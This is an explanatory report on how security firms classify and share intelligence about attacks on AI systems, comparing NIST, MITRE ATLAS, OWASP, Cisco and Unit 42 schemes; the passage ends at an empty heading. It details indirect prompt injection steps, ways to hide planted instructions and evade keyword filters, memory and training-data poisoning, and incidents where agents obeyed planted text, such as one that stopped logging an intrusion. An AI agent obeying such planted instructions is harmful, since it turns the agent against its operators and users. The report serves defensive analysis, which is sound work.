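# Taxonomies of Real-World Attacks on AI Systems and the Sharing of Threat Intelligence Among Security Firms

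## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and how attacks are observed

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a deployed model, an AI agent or the software around them act against the interests of the operator or user. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, to carry out a task. Much of the early evidence about attacks came from researchers who staged them. Security firms now also find attacks in customers' traffic, on public web pages and on ordinary computers. They sort these attacks into taxonomies, which define named classes and the criteria for assigning attacks to them.

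The firms also publish and trade threat intelligence, which is analysed information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that defenders can act on. Much of it consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a domain, an address or a file hash that a security product can match. STIX, a standard machine-readable format, lets one firm's software read another's indicators. Organisations in a single sector, such as banking, exchange threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Competing security firms exchange indicators and unpublished research through the non-profit Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA).

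### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI attack" covers two different things, one of which is an attack on an AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a language model to score each CV. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the trick works, the tool acts against the interests of the recruiter using it.

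*AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, mentions criminals who sell AI-powered phishing and deepfakes for as little as $400 a month. In attacks like these, which use AI, the model does what its operator wants, and the victim is the person who opens the message.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction. Its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) puts the protection of AI systems under "Secure" and resistance to AI-enabled attacks under "Thwart". The two require different defenses, such as a better mail filter to stop a phishing email and changes to the recruiter's tool to stop the doctored CV. An attack that uses one model to write the text that hijacks another belongs under both headings.

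### An indirect prompt injection, step by step

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction into the AI system to override its intended instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that the system later reads, such as a web page or an email, without interacting with the system directly. The text or code that carries the instruction is called the payload. A jailbreak is wording meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and attackers often add one to an injection.

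Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, contains a real attempt that shows the sequence:

1. The attacker plants text where an AI system is likely to read it. Here the place was a scam advertisement for military-style glasses. Text hidden in the page's code told any AI reviewer that a compliance team had already cleared the advertisement and that the reviewer should approve it.
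2. Someone with no connection to the attacker gives an agent a task. In this case that would be an advertising platform whose agent checks new advertisements.
3. The agent fetches the page. It may receive the underlying code or text extracted from it, including passages that a browser never displays to a person.
4. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions, any request from a user and the contents of the page into one stretch of text, the model's context.
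5. The model continues from that text. It may carry on with the review. It may also treat the planted passage as its latest orders, in which case the agent approves the scam.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad-checking agent, so the last step remains a possibility. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that the instruction can sit in a tool as well as in data, and that the attack may need no input from the user, which would shorten the sequence. For example, an assistant that sorts incoming mail on its own could be attacked this way.

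The attack is possible because instructions and data share a single context. Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine which part of a request is data, so that the engine never runs that part as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. He accepts that developers can make an attack harder by marking the untrusted part or training a model to give it less weight, but he doubts that any such measure will remove the problem.

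### Why the harm depends on permissions

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The comparison emphasizes that the possible harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. If a planted instruction reaches a model that can only write summaries, the worst result is a bad summary and whatever a reader does with it. If the model can call tools, he says the worst result is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

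In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security firm Check Point, describes an attack on a company that used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of intrusion. The attackers put an order in a free-text header field of a web request, telling the agent to stop logging traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent read the log entry and stopped recording. The attackers later used another hidden message to tell it to resume. The order would have done much less if the agent had been able to read the logs but not change what went into them. This is one vendor's account of an unnamed company, so it illustrates how such an attack can work but is not evidence of how common such attacks are.

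Letting an assistant keep notes between sessions is also a permission that attackers can exploit, because the assistant can store a planted falsehood and act on it weeks later. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says the risk is greatest when an assistant has both memory and permission to act, though he adds that mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique so far.

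One design rule that follows, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. This would make the agent less useful, because acting on incoming mail is much of what people want it to do.

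### Countermeasures that work like attacks

People other than criminals also plant instructions for AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed 15,387 such instructions in web pages and server responses, many of them site owners' attempts to keep automated readers away from personal data or copyrighted text. In a survey of the web published in April 2026, Google also found instructions meant only to add useful context to AI summaries of a page.

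The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. A developer found that ordinary queries to the Chinese cloud provider returned English text asking his AI agent for his login name, his public IP address, the address of his code repository and the instructions the agent was working under. Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the responses, described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said that it would stop sending them as prompts. The acknowledgement confirms where the text came from, but what triggered it is less clear. The company blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer got the same text after a single request.

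This was an attack under the definition given at the start, because the text would have led the user's agent to hand over information that his queries did not require. A security motive does not change that. By the same reasoning, a site owner who makes a scraper produce garbage is carrying out an attack, because this harms the scraper's operator. A polite notice asking AI systems not to crawl a page is closer to an ordinary access rule. Two firms can therefore report very different numbers of attacks from identical pages, depending on how they classify such cases.

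### Supporting software and training data

Some attacks on AI systems work without causing the model to misread anything. Attackers can flood an inference server, the machine that runs a model and returns its answers, with requests or exploit a flaw in its software, as they can with any other server. Tool servers connect a model to outside data and functions, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic. No Starch Press lists both badly secured tool servers and rogue servers that impersonate legitimate ones as threats. Developers also leave access keys in their notebooks and code, and anyone who finds a key can use the model at its owner's expense or reach the data behind it. Standard security measures, such as patching, access control and cancelling exposed keys, work against these attacks.

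An attack on training data takes place before anyone uses the system. The attacker alters or adds examples so that the model learns something false, or behaves badly only when a particular trigger appears. No Starch Press notes that the triggered kind is much harder to identify, and that research environments, where training happens, tend to have weaker protection than live ones. A poisoned model exposes all its users to the fault, whereas an injected web page affects only the agents that read it. Removing the poisoned data after training does not undo what the model learned from it.

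### What a taxonomy is for

Because attacks can take so many routes, a total count is of little use to a defender. A taxonomy lets defenders count similar attacks together and see which classes deserve money and attention. It also helps them match each report to a defence. They can block the domain of a malicious page, send a leaked key to whoever can cancel it, and return a suspect data set to the people who train the model. The best-known schemes are MITRE ATLAS, which classifies attacks by tactics (the attacker's goals at each stage) and techniques (the methods used to reach them), and the NIST (2025) taxonomy, which classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals and knowledge.

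Three tests help in judging any such scheme, and the coding by Khodayari and colleagues shows how hard each is to pass. The first is that the classes should not overlap. Theirs overlap by design, because a text with two purposes gets two labels, so the totals of their six main classes add up to 20,249 for 15,387 instructions. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the data must carry both a label from the "offensive" class of system disruption and one from the "defensive" class of data protection. Readers therefore cannot work out the number of hostile sites from those totals. The double labels are justified, because a site may well return nonsense to shield its users' profiles. But they suggest that the list mixes the effect an author wants with the reason for wanting it, which separate lists would record more clearly.

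The classes should also cover the cases. Khodayari and colleagues use a fallback class for instructions that clearly try to override the model's task but give no clue to their purpose. It holds 2,632 instructions, about 17 per cent. A fallback makes the scheme formally complete, but one this large means that the criteria depend on information the evidence often does not contain.

Finally, two coders working independently should assign the same label. Khodayari and a fellow researcher's team checked this with 200 random samples from each reviewer's share and settled disagreements by discussion. This makes the labels consistent within one team, but it does not establish that another firm would assign them the same way. Motive is harder to agree on than where a text sits on a page.

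### How attacks come to light

Product telemetry is the data that security products and services collect automatically while customers use them. A web crawl copies public pages in bulk so that researchers can search them for planted instructions. A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers and record what they do. An incident report is a victim's, vendor's or journalist's account of something that went wrong. In a laboratory test, researchers attack a system themselves and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

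### Planted, encountered, obeyed, harmful

These methods detect an attack at different stages, which reports often conflate. An attempt is planted when the payload is in place, encountered when an AI system takes it in, obeyed when the system follows the payload's instructions, and harmful when someone loses something as a result.

The advertisement for glasses is firm evidence that an attack was planted, but not that it reached any later stage. The Alibaba Cloud text got further because it appeared in the results of an agent's queries, but The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had returned the data. Merveille's log-reading agent followed the instructions, and the company lost its record of an attack in progress.

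TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a case in which the stages of an attack are hard to tell apart. Forever Security, a security firm, found a file of instructions for AI agents in a customer's downloads folder. The instructions, disguised as engineering notes, were to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm then reproduced the attack on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The file was therefore planted in a real attack, but the clearest evidence that agents obey it comes from a test. TechRadar writes both that the file turned the customer's agent rogue and that the firm stopped the attack before meaningful damage, so there is some doubt about how far the agent got.

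Unit 42 rates the severity of attacks from low to critical by the attacker's intent, because defenders can rarely see which payloads succeed. An attack rated "critical" would be very damaging if it worked, but it may never have reached an agent.

The number of harmful attacks is roughly the number of instructions planted, times the average number of encounters with each, times the share of encounters in which the system follows the instruction, times the share of those that do damage. A crawl estimates the number planted. A laboratory test estimates how often systems follow the instructions, but it doesn't measure encounters because the researchers feed the payload to the model themselves. Khodayari and colleagues did both. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, in four formats, and the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6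 per cent.

Multiplying that rate by the study's count of planted instructions would not give the number of victims, because the study did not measure how often working agents visit those pages. The models only had to summarise a page and had no tools to misuse, and Khodayari and colleagues warn against reading the result as a rate of compromise for complete agents. Product telemetry could supply the number of encounters, as long as the product sits between the agent and the page and records what the agent does next.

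## Catalogues built from research and expert judgement

Experts compile the best-known taxonomies of attacks on AI systems from published research, reported incidents and red-team exercises, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. An attack can therefore enter a catalogue before it has harmed anyone. These taxonomies, which use little telemetry, include NIST's, MITRE ATLAS and the lists of the security organisation OWASP. In December 2025 Cisco, which sells network and security products, published a framework that aims to cover what the other three leave out.

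### NIST's taxonomy of published attacks

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, is based on a review of the research literature. It has over 400 references, according to *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a practitioner guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The taxonomy can include an attack that researchers have described in print even if there is no sign that criminals use it.

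NIST first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a fraud detector, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then sorts attacks within each branch by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information or misuse the model. Supply chain attacks form a further group.

The catalogue further divides attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. Data poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens once the model is in use, when an attacker alters an input, such as a malware file, so that the model misclassifies it. The catalogue also takes into account what the attacker knows about the model. "Black-box evasion" has its own number because an attacker who can only send inputs and look at the outputs has to work differently from one who has a copy of the model.

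Kiribuchi and colleagues, whose tables refer to 22 of NIST's numbered classes, find the scheme hard to use because sorting by objective makes the same method appear several times. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three numbers because it appears under different system types and objectives. They consider "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" to be the same attack, classified under two objectives. If they are right, the scheme breaks the rule that classes should not overlap, and an organisation that counts its incidents by NIST class may count some twice.

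Their own scheme sorts attacks by technical method alone. It has eleven attack types, one of which, prompt injection, covers six of NIST's classes. This makes the scheme easier to apply but less detailed. For example, talking a chatbot into revealing its operator's instructions falls in the same class as using it to break into a connected database.

### ATLAS and its case studies

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, explains that ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK and adds two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers how much access the attacker has to the model, from sending it queries to holding its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The second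 covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

In 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy of it. They searched the copy for inputs that it handled wrongly, then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An ATLAS case study lists the techniques in such an attack in the order they were used, so defenders can check whether anyone in their own organisation would have noticed each step.

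MITRE accepts several kinds of evidence. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), which does research with private companies, describes ATLAS as a record of real attacks and of realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The readme file for MITRE's *ATLAS* adds a third source, "the state of the possible from academic research". For years a reader could not easily tell which kind of evidence stood behind a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced a remedy in September 2025, a "technique maturity" field with three levels:

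- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATLAS has grown quickly since then. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 112 techniques and sub-techniques, and 33 case studies. By August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, it had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives the same total of 178 techniques and sub-techniques, and also lists 68 case studies and 37 mitigations.

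Part of this growth comes from more people doing the work. In 2024 the Center started the Secure AI project so that its member companies could contribute to ATLAS. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) reports that 16 members supported the first year's programme. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. The doubling of the case studies in under a year is therefore poor evidence that attacks doubled.

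None of these totals separates real attacks from exercises, so 68 is only an upper limit on the number of case studies that are real attacks. Secondary accounts often blur the difference. For example, CyberDefenders describes the 57 case studies in the May 2026 release as real attacks on real systems, but its guide opens with the Microsoft exercise.

Only one of the four examples that CyberDefenders then lists is clearly the work of hostile outsiders. In 2016 users fed coordinated abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Two other examples come from researchers or red teams, and the fourth describes prompt injection and jailbreaks in general, without naming a victim.

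Some entries are hard to classify even when the details are available. The security firm Trend Micro contributed a case study that it says is based on a "real-world scenario", but the study describes how an attack on a software supplier *could* poison a model under development. Exercises and scenarios evidently make up a good part of the collection, though a handful of examples chosen by vendors isn't enough to estimate a percentage.

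### OWASP's lists and Cisco's framework

OWASP, known for its top ten security risks in web applications, uses the same format for software built on large language models in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (version 2025). The list covers application weaknesses, including prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain vulnerabilities and leakage of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A developer can work through ten weaknesses before releasing a product, which would be difficult with ATLAS's 178 entries. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the list's clarity but note that it gives little information about what an attacker must be able to do or how the attacks work. OWASP also publishes a top ten for agentic applications, which are built around AI agents.

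Cisco tried to include everything, whereas a ten-item list is limited to what its compilers think matters most. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Below these are procedures, the exact instructions and tools that attackers use, which the team did not try to count because they are so numerous and change so fast. A separate part of the framework lists 25 categories of harmful content.

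Chang and colleagues argue that each older scheme covers only part of the problem. They object mainly that most frameworks treat attacks and harmful content as separate subjects, although one attacker may use a prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. They also find too little on the stages of a system's life before and after deployment, on images and audio, and on agents that use tools or work together. They score the frameworks on seven such dimensions, giving Cisco's own full marks on all seven and ATLAS, NIST and OWASP full marks on one each.

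Chang and colleagues' comparison, published by Cisco, grades rival catalogues against Cisco's own design goals. This tends to favour Cisco, and at least one of the grades looks wrong. The comparison gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but the ATLAS release of September 2025, three months earlier, had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. The "No" may be fair for attacks that pass between several agents, but it was already out of date for tools.

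The complaint about content is partly about scope. When a model produces toxic text without an attacker's involvement, that is a failure but not an attack, so a taxonomy of attacks can omit it and still be complete. Cisco's broader scheme suits a company that wants one list for both its security team and its content moderators.

### One email in four catalogues

A hypothetical attack shows how much the choice of catalogue matters. A company's AI office assistant can read an employee's mail, open her files and send messages. An outsider sends her an email that includes instructions for the assistant to find the confidential salary plan and forward it to an outside address. When she asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant forwards the file.

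| Catalogue | Classes that fit | What the classes lose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015); compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | The order of events, and a single label for counting |
| ATLAS | LLM prompt injection; data from AI agent tools; exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | A single name for the whole attack, and how much the stolen file mattered |
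| OWASP's list for language-model applications | Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, among its ten entries | The steps between the weakness and the loss, and what the attacker needed |
| Cisco | Goal hijacking (OB-001), the objective that covers prompt injection | The theft, unless the analyst adds a second objective |

ATLAS gives an investigator the fullest account of the theft. Its three techniques correspond to three points where the company might have stopped it: when the email arrived, when the assistant opened the file and when the assistant sent the message. They are less convenient for a yearly total, because the company has to choose one of the three to represent the incident.

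Two analysts can both follow NIST's scheme and still classify the same attack differently. One may choose "indirect prompt injection" because of how the instruction arrived, and another may choose "misaligned outputs" because of what the assistant did. Their totals would then differ.

Cisco avoids such duplicates by assigning each technique to one primary objective, although Chang and colleagues admit that a technique often serves several. In this case, the sender hijacked the assistant's goal only to get the salary plan, so a report that recorded only "goal hijacking" would omit the loss, which is what the company's lawyers care about. OWASP's two entries cover both the weakness and the loss, which is probably enough for the developer who has to fix the assistant. Since the assistant uses tools, that developer should also consult OWASP's list for agents.

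The example assumes that the attack worked. If the assistant had ignored the planted line, an analyst could still have recorded a prompt injection under all four schemes, so the outcome needs a separate entry.

### How far the taxonomies agree

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, merged the attack classes from existing surveys and taxonomies into a "meta-taxonomy" of six categories. They needed a common set of classes to compare the flaws that AI vendors ask outsiders to report with the flaws that academics study. Their literature search found 146 articles, which they screened for surveys and taxonomies that classify attacks broadly, excluding work on detection, defence or usability. To check for missing classes, they reviewed 359 papers from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

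Six categories can hold this much research, which suggests that specialists recognise roughly the same broad families of attack. The evidence is modest, though, because the same team merged the classes and checked the result, and categories this broad can hide a lot of disagreement about where one attack ends and another begins. The original taxonomies are also not independent of one another, and catalogues that draw on the same papers will tend to contain the same attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the sources in NIST's report played a substantial part in their analysis.

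The vendors' policies are a harder test, because a vendor that accepts a class of flaw has to deal with the reports and may have to pay for them. Piao and colleagues examined 264 vendors, only 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten vendors accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them, while ten accepted harmful or insecure output and twelve excluded it. Google rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely.

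So vendors agree when the outcome is a familiar kind of breach, but much less when the only result is text that the model should not have written. Piao and colleagues connect this to an unsettled question about whether AI flaws are different in kind from other software flaws. On one view they are, because attacks exploit rules that the model learned from data and that no programmer wrote. On the other, only the outcome matters, and a command that leaks private data is a security flaw whether it works on a database or on a language model. Someone who holds the second view would file the salary email under "unauthorised data access" and see little need for a new taxonomy. Classifying by outcome is a reasonable way to decide how urgent a report is, but it doesn't tell the developer what to repair, since the repair for a database would not work on the assistant.

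### The possible and the frequent

The main criticism of expert catalogues is that they list attacks that could happen alongside attacks that happen every day, with little to distinguish them. If a security team with limited time treats every entry alike, it may spend a month on a technique seen only in the laboratory and fail to monitor for common attacks.

If experts write catalogues from the research literature, their entries will reflect what researchers find interesting or easy to publish. Piao and colleagues offer some support for this. They compared vendors' policies and academic papers with 320 incidents from a public database and found that vendors and academics concentrate on technical flaws, while most of the incidents concern unsafe content. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, since the database also covers harms that need no attacker, such as discrimination and misinformation.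 Kiribuchi and colleagues list as a gap in ATLAS that it has no entry for Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it, but a team deciding what to monitor next week may not need that entry.

Defenders of the catalogues reply that security teams must prepare for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Their argument is strongest for attacks that leave few traces, such as poisoning with a hidden trigger, which may be absent from incident records either because it is rare or because it goes undetected. A list made only from observed attacks would favour those that are easiest to detect.

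Companies also make design decisions before incidents occur. ATLAS listed the poisoning of an agent's memory in September 2025, although according to Kasabji it is still mainly a researchers' technique. A company about to give its assistant a memory can use the warning now, while it is still easy to limit what the assistant may store.

Red teams have a similar need. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques into a test, where an attack only has to be plausible. For example, a team might poison a document that the system retrieves, use a jailbreak to widen what the agent will do, and then misuse a tool to reach a database. ATT&CK would supply the ordinary steps, such as using stolen passwords.

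The reply justifies including unseen attacks in a catalogue, but not presenting them as equal to common ones. MITRE's maturity levels answer part of the criticism well, because readers can now filter out techniques that have worked only in research. However, the levels don't measure frequency. One real incident is enough for "Realized", so a technique that attackers used once in 2021 has the same label as one they use daily. Readers who filter for that level alone also miss the poorly detected attacks that the catalogue was meant to highlight.

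A better division would be by the reader's task. People who design or test a system can use the whole catalogue, while people who monitor a live one need to know which techniques are appearing and how often. The catalogues can help firms collect that information, though they don't contain it. Expel, which monitors customers' systems for intrusions, now labels its detections with ATLAS techniques. If enough firms did the same and published their totals, readers could see which techniques attackers use most. Unit 42 took a more direct approach in its March 2026 taxonomy, which starts from what the firm's own products recorded.

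## A catalogue built from a security firm's telemetry

Unit 42's taxonomy covers only indirect prompt injection on web pages. It excludes poisoned training data, stolen keys and attacks on inference servers, but it includes figures for how often the more common classes appeared.

Earlier real cases had mostly been petty. Job applicants hid "hire me" lines in their CVs, academics hid requests for kind reviews in their papers, and site owners tried to deter scrapers or promote their pages. By contrast, researchers had demonstrated much more damaging attacks. Unit 42 concluded from its telemetry that attackers had begun to close this gap and were using the technique as a weapon. How well the data support that conclusion depends a good deal on how the firm classified the cases it found.

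### Attacker intent and severity

The taxonomy has two axes. One is the attacker's intent, for which Unit 42 has 13 classes in four levels of severity:

| Severity | Definition | Intents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Disrupts the system's efficiency or output without lasting harm or influence on critical business decisions | Irrelevant output; benign anti-scraping; minor resource exhaustion |
| Medium | Steers the system's reasoning or output in the attacker's favour, outside financial matters | Recruitment manipulation; review manipulation; AI access restriction |
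| High | Seeks direct financial gain, or delivers scams and phishing | Content moderation bypass; SEO poisoning; unauthorised transactions |
| Critical | Targets infrastructure, the model's core integrity or private data on a broad scale | Data destruction; sensitive information leakage; system prompt leakage; denial of service |

"AI access restriction" means making an assistant refuse to process a page, for example by triggering its safety filters. "SEO poisoning" means pushing a malicious site to the top of an assistant's recommendations, and "denial of service" means overloading the computer that hosts the system until it crashes.

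The firm also attaches a typical motive to each severity level. Low-severity authors are playful or protective, and high-severity ones are "malicious and predatory". But a protective motive can still have severe consequences. One page in the published cases contains hidden instructions for any visiting AI system to delete every file on its machine and then run a command that would crash it. Unit 42 rated the page critical, even though it describes the instructions as an attempt to block AI analysis and data extraction, which seems to be a protective motive.

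That rating makes sense for a company that wants to know what would happen if its agent obeyed the command, but it is a poor guide to how many criminals are at work. Although the axis is called "intent", the scores mostly reflect the worst outcome the command could cause.

### Twenty-two ways to hide and phrase an instruction

The other axis is payload engineering, which is how the attacker builds the instruction and places it on the page. Unit 42 lists 22 techniques, of which ten are delivery methods and twelve are jailbreak methods.

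Five of the delivery methods make the text invisible to people. The attacker can shrink it to zero size, move it off the edge of the screen, make it transparent, match it to the background, or use the page's styling to stop the browser drawing it (Unit 42 calls this CSS rendering suppression). Two more put the text where ordinary page-reading software tends to ignore it, either in an attribute of an HTML tag or in a data block inside an image file. Another method uses a script to assemble the instruction after the page has loaded, when a scanner may already have finished. The last two add the instruction to the end of a legitimate web address, after the # sign, or leave it in plain view.

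Unit 42 uses "jailbreak" broadly, for anything in the wording that helps an instruction get past safeguards. Nine of the twelve methods it lists hide the words from keyword filters while keeping them legible to a model. Attackers put invisible characters between letters, swap in look-alike letters from other alphabets, split a command across several parts of the page, garble the punctuation, reverse the direction of the text, or encode it in one of four ways.

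The other three methods rely on the meaning of the text. An attacker can repeat the command in several languages, in case a filter only works in English. They can also close the block of data that the model is reading and start a false one, which might contain a ready-made approval. Finally, they can use social engineering, by claiming authority or urgency or by asking the model to play a role that has no rules.

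### The advertisement with 24 instructions

Most of this list comes from the scam advertisement for military-style glasses that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. Visitors saw a fake discount and made-up comments, and a "Buy Now" button took them to a checkout on another site. The page's code contained 24 attempts to inject essentially the same instruction, to approve the advertisement.

The attempts are repeated because a security product might catch 23 of them and still let the reviewing system read the remaining one. Some attempts also target particular defences. One script stored its instruction in encoded form, waited until early scans were likely to be over, then decoded it and placed it off-screen. Another drew the words as a picture, which some AI systems read by character recognition.

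The attackers had labelled the attempts in the code as numbered layers, with the name of the trick beside each. They seem to have been working through a list of known methods. Unit 42's illustrations of 20 of the 22 techniques appear to come from this one page, so the taxonomy mainly reflects how thorough the page's author was. The exceptions are visible text and the web-address trick. Unit 42's summary describes all 22 as techniques that attackers used in the wild, but its only example of the web-address trick is HashJack, which other researchers demonstrated.

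Unit 42 headed its account of the case "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", but it claims only that this was the first reported page *designed* to get past an AI ad reviewer. It knows of no deployed reviewer that the page got past. SoftwareSeni, a software company, missed this distinction in a summary on its site, *IPI in the Wild*, which says that the page succeeded in December 2025 and that a review agent approved the advertisement.

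### Classifying the published cases

Unit 42 published twelve further cases with their labels. Four of them show the range:

| What the page contains | Intent | Delivery | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden order to send $5,000 through an online payment service | Unauthorised transactions | CSS rendering suppression | High |
| A personal site that tells AI screeners its owner is extremely qualified | Recruitment manipulation; benign anti-scraping | Transparency; off-screen positioning | Medium |
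| An essay with a hidden request to print "cabbage" five million times | Minor resource exhaustion | CSS rendering suppression | Low |
| A copyright notice in a footer that also seeks a company's contact data | Sensitive information leakage | Visible plain text | Critical |

The personal site turns some AI agents away and tries to influence others. These intents fall under different levels, and Unit 42 gave the site the higher rating. The ratings can be mechanical. A visible request for contact data in a personal page's footer ranks above an attempt to take $5,000 because leaking private data is critical by definition.

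All twelve cases have the jailbreak label "social engineering", and only one has a second jailbreak label. The cabbage request has it even though its text does little more than tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. In practice, the label seems to cover any command written in ordinary words.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, offer a way to divide Unit 42's class. They sort injections only by how the text is built to change the model's behaviour. They treat the attacker's goal and the hiding place separately, since an attacker can change either and still use the same construction. Their six classes depend on which part of the text influences the model, such as its apparent source, the reason it gives for complying, or the role it assigns to the model. A fake administrator's marker, a claim that a compliance team has already cleared an advertisement, and an invitation to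 play a model without rules would probably go into three different classes, whereas Unit 42 puts them all in one. The finer division would help a defender, since a filter that removes fake system markers does nothing about a false claim of prior approval.

### How often each class appeared

The most common intent in Unit 42's telemetry was irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and content moderation bypass at 9.5 per cent. Access restriction and SEO poisoning each made up 8.1 per cent, and unauthorised transactions 6.2 per cent. The named classes in the top two levels account for at least 38 per cent of the total. This is the article's best support for the claim that attackers have become more serious, but more than a third of that 38 per cent is data destruction, the class that includes the page apparently written to stop scrapers.

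Visible plain text was the most common delivery method at 37.8 per cent, followed by HTML attributes (19.8 per cent) and CSS rendering suppression (16.9 per cent). A scanner that looked only for invisible text would miss more than a third of the attempts. Social engineering accounted for 85.2 per cent of jailbreak methods, false data structures for 7.0 per cent and multilingual instructions for 2.1 per cent.

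These figures show that the 22 techniques are far from equally common. Seven of the twelve jailbreak methods, including look-alike letters and all four kinds of encoding, together account for about 2 per cent. The advertisement for glasses was also unusual in its repetition, since 75.8 per cent of pages contained a single injection. (SoftwareSeni misreports these as "single-purpose pages with no other content".) A defender with a limited budget would do better to start with blunt commands in ordinary language than with rare encodings.

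### What the percentages leave out

Unit 42 gives no sample size, so the "data destruction" category could contain ten pages or ten thousand. The firm also doesn't report how many pages it checked, over what period, or its detector's error rate. The shares describe the mix of attacks among the firm's detections, but they can't show how common such attacks are on the web or whether they are increasing.

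It also isn't clear what the firm counted. Several published cases have two intents or two delivery methods, yet the shares in each chart add up to roughly 100 per cent. Either the analysts picked one label per detection, or the percentages are shares of all labels. If they counted each injected instruction separately, a page with 24 instructions would count as much as 24 pages with one each. In a small sample, the glasses advertisement alone could then have put content moderation bypass in third place.

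The share for moderation bypass is also inconsistent, at 9.5 per cent in the article's text but 5.5 per cent in the written description attached to the chart. The share for HTML attributes differs too, at 19.8 per cent in the text and 18.6 per cent in the description. The text is probably right both times, because its figures bring the intents to 99.5 per cent and the delivery methods to exactly 100, while the description's figures bring them to 95.5 and 98.8. At 5.5 per cent, moderation bypass would also rank sixth among the named intents, not third as stated in the text. These look like slips in writing up the charts, with little effect on the findings.

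A more serious limitation is that Unit 42 publishes nothing about whether AI systems encountered the planted instructions or obeyed them. Although the data come from telemetry, the published distributions describe only the instructions themselves, much as data from a web crawl would.

The article ends with a list of websites and payment links as indicators of compromise. Palo Alto Networks shared its findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. The list includes both the $5,000 page and the harmless essay with the cabbage joke, so a firm that blocked every entry without checking its severity would keep its customers from reading the essay.

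### Forcepoint's ten payloads

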